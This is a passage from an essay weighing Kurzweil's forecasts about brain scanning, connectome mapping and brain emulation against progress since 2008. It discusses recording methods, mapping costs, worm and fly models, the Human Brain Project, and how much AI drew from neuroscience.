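To follow single neurons in a living brain, researchers have to put instruments inside the skull or study an animal they can see into, such as the transparent zebrafish larva. The tools for this have improved faster. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares current methods with those of 2008. Electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons carrying a molecule that glows when they are active. The largest such recordings have grown from a few thousand neurons to about a million in the mouse cortex. Voltage imaging, which can show single electrical pulses, has gone from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands.

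Kurzweil told the radiologists that tools for seeing individual signals would be working within two or three years, and for animals he was nearly right. He was much too optimistic about the pace after that. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the flow of data, adjusted for how often each method samples the neurons, has increased about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the number of neurons researchers can record at once rises by the same factor over 25 years, doubling in just under four years. Both rates are exponential, as Kurzweil expected, but doubling every year since 2008 would have produced a gain of more than 100,000-fold.

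Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have come closest with the zebrafish larva, at about 80 percent, and the worm *C. elegans*, at about half. Most of these recordings last minutes or hours, and the microscope often takes between 1 and 30 pictures a second, too few to separate the pulses of many neurons. Researchers usually have to hold the animal's head in place, so they learn little about natural behaviour.

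A million neurons is only about 1 percent of a mouse's brain. Doctors and researchers can record single neurons in people only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because the limits are physical.

### Scanning from inside

Kurzweil proposed nanobots as a way around these limits. In his 2001 essay, he expected them by around 2030. In 2005 he brought the date forward to the 2020s, and Kurzweil (2007) predicted that by 2029 sophisticated nanobots would be interacting with neurons inside the human brain. He has since moved the date back. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*, reports a talk in which he predicted nanobots in the brain's capillaries in the 2030s, and NAB Amplify quotes him giving the same decade in a 2024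 TED talk. The 2029 date has not yet passed, but there is little sign of the technology.

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, described the physical difficulties facing Kurzweil's nanobot in an essay with the same title as Aaronson's, *The Singularity Is Far*. The nanobot would be seven micrometres across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. Linden compares it to a Volkswagen Beetle trying to get through a car park where SUVs are parked half an inch apart on storey after storey, with crucial cables running through the gaps. The SUVs represent neurons and other cells, and the cables represent proteins and sugars that carry signals between neighbouring cells. Linden asks how the robot, even with a jet engine and a cutting laser, could get through without destroying tissue along its path.

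The robot would also need its own power source, and it would have to evade microglia, brain cells that attack and engulf foreign bodies, all without disturbing the activity that researchers wanted to measure. Linden calls these problems enormous but not unsolvable in principle, though he disputes Kurzweil's timetable.

Advocates of nanorobots had thought about this before Linden wrote. Robert Freitas, who studies designs for medical nanorobots, suggested that a robot could break the contacts between the cells ahead of it and reseal them behind it. Kurzweil also proposed keeping the robot inside the blood vessels. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the robot could reach it with an arm about 50 micrometres long and less than 20 nanometres thick, or scan it with light.

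A robot that stays in the capillaries would avoid Linden's car park, but its arm would still have to pass between tightly packed cells, and the arm would be more than 2,500 times as long as it is thick. The optical scanner Kurzweil had in mind was a laboratory camera, which engineers would have to shrink to fit inside a robot the size of a blood cell.

The physicist Richard Jones doubts that engineers should try to shrink familiar machines. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he explains that in the wet interior of a cell, molecules constantly jostle any tiny object, surfaces stick together strongly, and viscosity matters far more than inertia. Cells use mechanisms that suit these conditions, such as molecules that assemble themselves or change shape. The nearest things to medical nanobots so far are the particles that carry drugs to tumours and those that delivered the mRNA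 in Covid-19 vaccines, and they work in a similar way.

In 2005 Jones listed six practical obstacles to the kind of nanotechnology Kurzweil relies on, and he sees little progress on them since. Some proponents blame a conservative scientific establishment for the lack of progress. Jones replies that the disputes were mostly American, and that if the technology were easy, someone in China would probably have built it by now. Others expect advanced AI to solve the problem, but in the brain loop the scans have to come before the AI.

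### How researchers map a dead brain

The approach that did speed up is another one Kurzweil described in 2001, which is to cut a dead brain into thin slices and examine them one at a time. Its product is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The usual method has four steps:

1. Researchers preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick.
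2. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another.
3. Software lines up the photographs to form a three-dimensional image, then traces the outline of each neuron from slice to slice.
4. People proofread the result. They look for places where the software has broken one neuron into fragments or joined two separate ones, and correct them.

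Kurzweil underestimated the detail this would take. He wrote in 2001 that a planned scan of a mouse, at a resolution of just under 200 nanometres, was getting very close to what reverse engineering required. Zanichelli and colleagues base their whole-brain estimates on a resolution of 10 nanometres. That is 20 times finer in each direction, so the same piece of tissue yields 8,000 times as much data. In Kurzweil's defence, he did not think researchers needed to record every connection.

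The first connectome was that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The biologist Gerry Rubin was a graduate student at the British laboratory that made it. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that by the time he arrived in 1971, the laboratory had bought a giant computer to assemble the map by machine vision. After about two years, the researchers realised that computers were nowhere near powerful enough, as theirs had only 64 kilobytes of memory. They printed the photographs instead and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years.

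Half a century later, computers can do what that laboratory wanted. One of Google's tracing programs, called a flood-filling network, is a neural network that starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *A connectomics milestone* how their team and its partners used such tools to map half of a female fruit fly's brain, containing 25,000 neurons, by 2020, and then a male's whole central nervous system. The table compares four of the main maps.

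| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Part covered | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 | whole nervous system | 15 years, with tracing by hand |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | about 140,000 | about 50 million | whole brain | dozens of laboratories |
| Mouse, 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 0.2 percent of the brain | seven years, more than 150 scientists |
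| Male fruit fly, 2026 | 166,000 | 125 million | brain and nerve cord | about four years to build the map |

The worm map combined tissue from five animals. Its synapse count leaves out about 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 direct electrical connections between cells. The FlyWire consortium mapped the female fly's brain. It pooled the expertise of laboratories around the world, according to IFLScience's *World's First Google Maps For An Entire Brain Is Here*. The neuron and synapse counts for the fly's brain come from the online edition of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

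The mouse map, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, the team cut the tissue into 25,000 slices and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. They had first recorded the activity of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so this is one of the few maps that combine wiring with recorded activity. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in the map.

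HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* announced the male fly's map in October 2025, and *Cell* published the map in September 2026. The table's figure of four years comes from The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, whereas Januszewski and Jain describe a decade-long partnership. Google's team is also working on vertebrates. In 2026 it helped map part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain and released a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and structure of one zebrafish larva's whole brain. A fully proofread map of a zebrafish brain is still to come.

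### What people still have to do

The worm's mappers averaged 20 neurons a year. At that rate, mapping the male fly would have taken more than 8,000 years. This comparison is crude because the fly had a much larger team. Cost per neuron is a better guide to the labour that better tools have saved. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron, a fall that Zanichelli and colleagues attribute to faster electron microscopes and AI tracing.

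This is a 165-fold improvement, and a strong point in favour of B1. But it took 39 years, so the cost halved about every five years, while the cost of computation halved every year and a half by Kurzweil's figures. Much better computers have made brain mapping cheaper, but not nearly in proportion to their own improvement.

One reason is proofreading, which has become the bottleneck. Januszewski and Jain write that a fly's brain still requires years of human effort to check and label the neurons' shapes. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing a way to automate this work, estimates that human proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of a project's cost. It has an interest in stressing the problem, but the estimates for a whole mouse brain are similar. If proofreading takes 95 percent of the budget, a free microscope would save at most 5 percent.

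Software is now reducing this burden too. Google's latest tracing system, PATHFINDER, became faster and more accurate when the team added synthetic neurons to its training data. In the male fly project, proofreaders' corrections were fed back into the tracing software, which then made fewer mistakes. This is a small working example of the tool loop, although people had to do work in each round.

E11 Bio is trying a different method, which gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of the same cell even if it has lost the branch that connects them. Researchers combine such labels with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. So far they have shown only that the labelling works in principle.

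### From a fly to a mouse to a person

The mouse, with about 70 million neurons, is the next large target. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites 2023 estimates by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, whose plan appears in *Scaling connectomics*. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and E11 Bio's version of the estimate allows 7 to 15 years for it. Proofreading alone would therefore cost $100 to $300 per neuron, at least as much as the entire cost per neuron in a zebrafish larva. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. The MICrONS sample has more than 4,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 750 in the male fly.

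The Wellcome figures may already be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest AI methods make at most a tenth as many of the most important errors, which cuts the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging it. If this held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. Nobody has yet tried the methods on that scale, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list proofreading among the main obstacles to mapping mammalian brains.

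*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) includes a chart in which the cost per neuron falls to about $1 by 2030. To get there from $100 in 2025, the cost would have to halve every nine months, about seven times as fast as it has on average since 1986. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 billion.

The largest human sample that researchers have mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. People have fully proofread 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging a whole human brain in five years with the equipment in the Wellcome estimate would require about 60,000 electron microscopes and cost $600 billion to $900 billion, excluding proofreading. The images would fill at least 2 billion terabytes, though new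 compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

Past growth is a poor guide to when researchers might finish mapping a human brain, because the record is short and the estimate depends heavily on the starting year. The largest proofread brain map grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2026, a doubling every 4.4 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, so at that pace researchers would finish a map around 2109. If the count starts in 2020, when the largest map had 25,000 neurons, the doubling time is 2.2 years and the date is about 2068, four decades earlier. Kurzweil's 2001 essay forecast complete maps of the human brain by the third decade of this century. That forecast can be ruled out with some confidence, because researchers would have to double the size of their largest map every eleven weeks to meet it by the end of 2030.

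Researchers can slice preserved brain tissue as finely as they like and image it for years, so more microscopes and better software will eventually be enough to map any brain. A living brain allows only brief recordings, through whatever openings the animal can tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of wiring to keep growing while recordings of activity lag far behind. A team that had finished the connectome of a mouse would know how all 70 million neurons connect, but with today's methods could have recorded the activity of only about one in a hundred of them.

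## Has more data about the brain brought faster understanding?

Better maps help the brain loop only if researchers can use them to learn how brains work. Under premises B2 and B3, researchers do this by building accurate models from their scans and then extracting principles from the models. Since 2024 researchers have had some success using fly connectomes to predict what particular neurons do. But nobody has yet used a map to explain how a whole nervous system works, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

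### Linden: data and insight

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the neuroscientist David Linden agrees with Kurzweil that computers, microscopes, scanners and DNA sequencers have improved exponentially and may well continue to. But he disputes that understanding of the brain therefore grows exponentially too. He argues that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, which has stayed on a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

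Linden's main example is the human genome. Biologists learned from the sequence that genes duplicate more often than expected, and that humans have fewer genes than predicted, with more complex regulation. He considers these findings important but "far from revelatory". Nobody could see from the finished sequence what makes humans unique, or how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. He thinks biologists learned more from discovering that cells can silence genes by attaching chemical groups to their DNA, and he credits such advances to small, slow projects.

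Linden's example from neuroscience is the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where in the mouse brain almost every gene is active. He calls it a wonderful tool that has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

Both examples show that a huge dataset doesn't always bring a sudden breakthrough. They are weaker evidence that understanding grows linearly, because Linden doesn't count insights or estimate their rate. Small laboratories also use sequencers and atlases, so big datasets may have sped up their work without being credited.

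### What would count as understanding?

Myers complained that Kurzweil had no baseline for his claim of exponential progress, and no way to measure how much researchers know about the brain or how much they still need to know. The same complaint applies to Linden, because a claim of linear progress also needs a unit of measurement. AI Impacts similarly argues that evaluating Paul Allen's claim that progress is too slow would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

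Understanding can be judged by several standards. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's standard that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. By a related standard, researchers understand a brain region when they can replace it with a synthetic part. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. B3 mainly requires understanding the procedure, because an engineer could reuse it in a machine made of different parts.

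Prediction is the easiest standard to score. Researchers can use a model to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done, then do the experiment. Most of the recent tests work this way, although a model can predict well without providing an explanation.

### Does the problem grow as people study it?

Exponential tools can produce linear progress if each step is much harder than the last. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) illustrates this with a technology in which each 1 percent improvement is ten times as difficult as the one before. If the tools double in power every year, they take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so researchers gain 1 percent every 3.3 years. Kurzweil's claim that tools improve exponentially and Linden's claim that understanding grows linearly would then both be true.

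Skepticblog's real example was speech recognition, which seemed in 2010 to have reached diminishing returns. It has since improved enormously, after engineers changed their methods. The difficulty of the next step therefore depends partly on the method.

Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, argues that scientific discoveries can also show that the goal is further away than it seemed. Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, compares brain science with astronomy. While engineers progressed from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the Sun belongs to a very large galaxy, and then that there are billions of galaxies. Spacecraft have left the solar system, but the known universe has grown much faster than their range. Similarly, chip makers are close to fitting as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists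 have learned that a neuron does far more than a transistor.

This analogy is flawed because discovering other galaxies did not move the Moon further away. Similarly, new details about neurons make the engineers' task harder only if a machine needs those details to work. Loeb himself expected large networks of simplified, 1950s-style neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

In 2011, Allen and Greaves made a more general version of the claim, which they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more complicated. They expected this in the brain because, they said, evolution and experience have refined every neural circuit individually, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes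 the passage and sees the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics.

A passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI* adds that science advances irregularly, with "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long periods of slow laboratory work. Newton's laws, for example, made the motions of the planets much simpler to describe. This irregularity undermines any smooth forecast, including one of steady slowing.

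Kurzweil replied on 19 October 2011 and pointed Allen and Greaves to the arguments in his book. One argument that bears directly on the complexity brake is that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's hundred trillion connections one by one, so much of the wiring must come from repeated patterns.

This is a good answer to the claim that evolution designed every circuit separately, but a small genome can still produce a nervous system that is hard to understand. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is only about 25 million bytes, and researchers still struggle to explain the worm's few hundred neurons. A human brain also contains what the person has learned, which is not in the genome.

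### A chip with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists often say that they lack data. Jonas and Kording avoided that problem by studying the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, because they had all the data on it and already knew how it worked. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, which is the equivalent of a complete connectome. The resulting simulation could run old video games.

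Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game and the other 385 stopped only some | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple operations such as adding |
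| Compare a transistor's activity with what is on the screen | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those transistors have no direct part in setting the brightness |
| Average the activity over each area | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Look for a few patterns that explain all the activity | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out instructions |

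The methods found real structure, but they did not produce the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and changes the contents of its registers. Jonas and Kording concluded that such methods may fail to explain the brain no matter how much data researchers collect.

This is strong evidence that data alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about neuroscience as a whole, because good experimenters do more than run standard analyses on whatever an animal happens to do. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of each game, and they acknowledged that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also warned against generalising too freely from chips to brains, but most of the differences they listed, such as the brain's hundreds of types of neuron, should make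 the brain harder to analyse.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

*C. elegans* is the longest test of what a connectome can explain. Its map dates from 1986, although *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the original map had a major gap in the ventral nerve cord.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time while filming the activity of the others. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then built a simulation from the wiring diagram and stimulated the same neurons in it. Synapse counts gave the strength of each connection, and data on gene activity suggested whether the connection would excite or inhibit the next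 neuron.

Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and the pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more. But the simulation was very poor at predicting the size of the responses across all pairs. Its R² was below 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time.

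Randi and colleagues tested whether the poor match came only from wrong guesses about the connections' strengths. They chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, using only connections on the map. The match improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release molecules that drift to other cells without passing through a synapse. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not react. Neural activity in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. The team compared these mutants with normal worms and found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

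The experiment was limited because the team immobilised the worms, whose added genes had already made them less active than wild ones, and because the simulation depended on assumptions about timing. Drifting molecules may also matter more in a tiny worm than in a large brain. Even so, 37 years after the wiring map appeared, it was still a poor guide to how strongly one neuron would affect another, which counts against any version of B2 that relies on wiring alone.

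Researchers are making progress on the worm by adding measurements of neural activity to the wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from the responses they had measured than from the wiring diagram. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, takes a similar approach to a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

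### What fly maps have predicted

Research on the fruit fly has gone better. One model represents each neuron in the fly's brain as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Researchers took the connection strengths from the connectome and fixed every other setting in advance. According to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), the model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

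The 2026 work extends this model to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, for a total of 172,433 neurons. The researchers kept all the old settings and trained nothing, to see what the wiring alone explains. They found that a pathway carries a signal when it supplies at least about 2 percent of its target's input. They traced the model's failures to an electrical synapse and ongoing brain activity, neither of which appears in the wiring diagram.

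Maps can also yield insights without a simulation. Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'* reports that the team behind that map found that local circuits in the relevant body part, rather than a central hub in the brain, control many behaviours.

Other researchers combine the wiring with machine learning. In 2024 a team trained an artificial network, wired like the fly's visual system, to detect moving objects in videos. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the activity of the network's artificial neurons matched recordings from real flies. In November 2026 some of the same researchers presented a virtual fly. They had linked 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract them, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual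 fly to turn, the activity of the neurons that adjust its gait followed a pattern similar to a living fly's.

The training makes such results harder to interpret. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The combination walked very much like a fly, even though a worm has no legs and its wiring could not explain how flies walk. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. The match between neurons in the virtual fly and those in living flies is better evidence, because it concerns how the model works internally.

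Researchers also need to check that the real wiring does better than other wiring would. *FlyHack* (2026) stress-tested the trained vision model and found that the behaviours it examined did not isolate an effect of the wiring. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared the fly's wiring with four kinds of randomised wiring. All five distinguished colours perfectly. At recognising shapes, the real wiring did better than random versions with the same total length of wiring and the same mix of short and long connections, but worse than versions without those limits. The fly's wiring seems to be good for its length and mix of connections, though not the best possible.

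Even the untrained models rely on information from outside the map. According to *Connectomes*, a September 2026 review, modellers have to use each connection's predicted chemical messenger to infer whether the connection excites or inhibits, and estimate its strength from the number of synapses. The review states that such simple models can make predictions only about groups of neurons.

The fly results are the best evidence for B2 so far. They came within about two years of the whole-brain map, whereas the worm's map still gave poor predictions after 37 years. This gives some reason to doubt that understanding must always grow at the same slow pace. But fly researchers could also draw on decades of work on the animal's genes and cell types, and many of the confirmed predictions concern fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. These findings are still far from the principles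 of human intelligence that B3 requires.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, tried to understand the brain by simulating it in full detail. He led the Blue Brain Project from 2005. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) describes a 2009 talk in which he announced that he would simulate a human brain and said, "We can do it within 10 years".

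In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded, for one of its largest research grants. Around 500 scientists worked on it over ten years, and it received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. It ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions, including six previously unknown ones in the prefrontal cortex. Its researchers also built computer models of individual patients' brains and began a trial with 356 people to test whether such models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start.

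Opinions differ on the Human Brain Project's record. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) concludes that the project established "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, told Scientific American that he saw only "bits of the brain". Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the project, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none.

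Blue Brain ended in 2024 with a model of the whole mouse brain. According to EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*, it also produced about 300 papers and more than 18 million lines of code. But Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says the models represent an average mouse brain, with less familiar areas simplified, and are not exact copies of any particular brain.

Markram described his simulation as a place to test ideas about the brain. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay agreed that this would be very valuable, but objected that researchers would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build such a simulation. Becker makes the same kind of objection to using simulations to develop scanners.

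The two projects are weaker evidence about Linden's claim than they may seem. Markram never had the flood of data that Linden was writing about. No one had mapped a mammal's brain, so his team had to fill the gaps with inferred connections. The Human Brain Project also had disputes over its management, and 18 laboratories left after its leaders cut research on cognition in 2014. The projects do show that supercomputers and hundreds of millions of euros could not make up for missing measurements within Markram's ten years.

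### Copying without understanding

Lincoln Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011) accepts Linden's claim that insight grows linearly but denies that this matters. Engineers might scan a brain in enough detail and reproduce it in a computer without knowing why it works, just as people can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics of cycling. Cannon's *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) gives the same answer to the complexity brake. It relies partly on exponential improvement in brain scanning, including functional MRI, though functional MRI still cannot show individual neurons.

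Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had set out this route more carefully in 2008, in a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They argued that engineers need only a detailed record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The plan also assumes that engineers can ignore everything below some level of detail coarser than atoms.

This worked for the chip. The Visual6502 team's map led to a perfect simulation, while Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain the same chip. But engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does, and this chip has only one type of transistor. Researchers had no such knowledge of the worm's neurons. Although the worm's map is much older than the chip's, they have had to measure the neurons' behaviour separately, and they are still doing so.

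Allen and Greaves anticipated the reply. According to AI Impacts' summary, they argue that even with good scans, researchers would still need to know how the parts behave, and that this knowledge is not growing exponentially either. Copying therefore avoids B3, but engineers still have to discover the local rules for every type of cell that matters.

### How much detail would a copy need?

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubts that nanobots will work, thinks that these rules go all the way down to molecules. Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded* begins by explaining why engineers can simulate a phone's processor without tracking its atoms. They designed its circuits to behave as clean switches despite small differences between transistors, so the simulation needs only the digital level, not the physical level beneath it.

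Jones sees no reason for evolution to have produced such a separation. In a brain, signals keep changing the hardware, because learning alters the strength and even the existence of synapses. Each synapse needs its own values in the equations. These values change over time, and nobody can measure them all in a living brain. The changes come from proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings. Single-celled organisms process information with such proteins, and neurons inherited this method. Jones concludes that the basic unit of computation is the molecule, and that a true simulation would need more computing power than any foreseeable advance could provide.

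Robin Hanson, an economist who has written a book about a future society of brain emulations, thinks this argument proves too much. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that bones, muscles and lungs also consist of molecules, yet engineers have built working replacements for many organs without modelling every molecule. He thinks evolution does design things, using separate modules with specialised functions. A brain processes signals, and a signal processor works reliably only if most of its physical details do not disturb the signals. Engineers would then need to identify the few properties that carry the signals and copy how each part turns inputs into outputs. Hanson cites the 200,000 people with artificial ears as proof that this works. He adds that some computer chips can rewire themselves, as brains do, and that randomness is easy to simulate.

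Artificial ears are good evidence about the brain's inputs but not about its internal workings. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve, and the user's brain then learns to interpret the unfamiliar signal. The implant does not have to reproduce that learning, the process in which Jones expects molecules to matter most.

The worm experiment partly supports both Jones and Hanson. Drifting molecules carried signals that no wiring diagram shows, as Jones would expect. But Randi and colleagues then measured how neurons respond to one another and, without simulating any molecules, predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring diagram did. This is close to the approach Hanson recommends. Hanson also says most people who expect emulation to succeed already expect scans to record a good deal of chemistry.

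Jones and Hanson are partly discussing different goals. Jones asks whether a computer could copy a particular person well enough for an observer to recognise them. The brain loop needs only a machine that is good at designing technology, and a copy could be good at this even without the original person's memories. A rough emulation might therefore be enough for the loop even if Jones is right about uploading, provided that intelligence doesn't depend on the details it loses.

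A test on a small animal could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers could train one fly to avoid an odour, leave another untrained, then scan both brains and build a model from each scan without fitting it to the fly's behaviour. If only the first model avoids the odour, and the result holds for many pairs of flies and many kinds of learning, a scan can capture what an animal has learned and Hanson's position becomes much stronger. Jones would be right only if models kept improving as researchers added finer chemical detail, all the way down to individual molecules. The failure of models of neurons and synapses would not be enough to show this.

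## Did AI need a theory of the brain, and can it now help to find one?

In the brain loop, engineers get the design of intelligent machines from brain science (B3 and B4), so slow progress in understanding brains should have held AI back. Kurzweil and Allen both said that AI depended on brain science, but disagreed about how soon researchers would understand the brain well enough. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* quotes both. Kurzweil said in 2006 that "we need to understand the principles of operation of the human intelligence". Allen wrote in 2011 that the software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which he thought researchers had barely begun to acquire.

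Kurzweil (2007) also held a weaker view. He called reverse engineering the brain "more of an existence proof" and agreed with Goertzel that people could reach human-level AI without looking at the brain. He pointed out that AI researchers had mostly worked that way, because brain scans were too blurry to help. He expected human-level AI to come from combining many methods over hundreds of steps.

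If Allen was right, AI should have stayed far below human ability until neuroscientists could explain cognition. On Kurzweil's weaker view, AI could get ahead of brain science.

### What AI took from the brain

Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the major leaps in AI share an origin in neuroscience, and they list specific findings that engineers turned into algorithms. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives a similar list but has a quite different conclusion. The table shows four of the clearest examples.

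| Method in AI | Idea from the study of brains or behaviour |
|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the model into a machine that learns |
| Convolutional networks, which analyse images in layers | David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex is organised as a hierarchy |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that bring reward | Animals learn by trial and error |
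| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal |

These ideas are mostly old and very simple. McCulloch and Pitts published their model in 1943, and Hubel and Wiesel did their first work on the visual cortex around 1960, long before the first connectome or functional MRI scanner. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and leaves out almost everything else a real neuron does. Becker writes that artificial networks resemble a brain about as much as a raincloud emoji resembles a storm. So AI drew something from neuroscience, but this history gives little support to the brain loop, in which ever better scans supply the design.

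### What AI did without

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, are even less like the brain. They use the transformer, a network design that engineers introduced in 2017. Before that, the leading design for language was the recurrent network, whose units feed their output back into the network, as neurons in the brain do. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. During training, an error signal has to travel back through all the earlier steps, and over a long text it tends to fade or grow out of control.

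A transformer avoids this by taking in all the words at once, each with a label for its position. The Transmitter points out that a transformer has no internal sense of time. ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it ran a separate program. Here, engineers made progress by removing a feature they had taken from the brain.

The brain's influence on the transformer's "attention" mechanism is more disputed. Zador and colleagues trace the mechanism to the principle that the cortex devotes its limited resources to the most relevant inputs. The Transmitter replies that the mechanism calculates how strongly each word in a text relates to every other, which is not what most neuroscientists mean by attention. The mechanism also multiplies one set of activities by another, which neurons could do only awkwardly. Engineers may have borrowed the general idea of selecting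 what matters, but people knew about attention from everyday life long before they could study it in the cortex.

Engineers also got a great deal from making the networks larger and giving them more text. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) observes that reasoning improves with scale in language models much as it did in the evolution of the human brain, but a similarity noticed afterwards doesn't show where the idea of scaling came from. Language models do depend on human brains, since people wrote the text they learned from, but engineers did not have to know how brains produced it. Kurzweil's 2001 essay had mentioned large neural networks and computers that read the world's literature as possible routes to AI, and these were much closer to what happened than the route he found most compelling.

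### How large is the debt?

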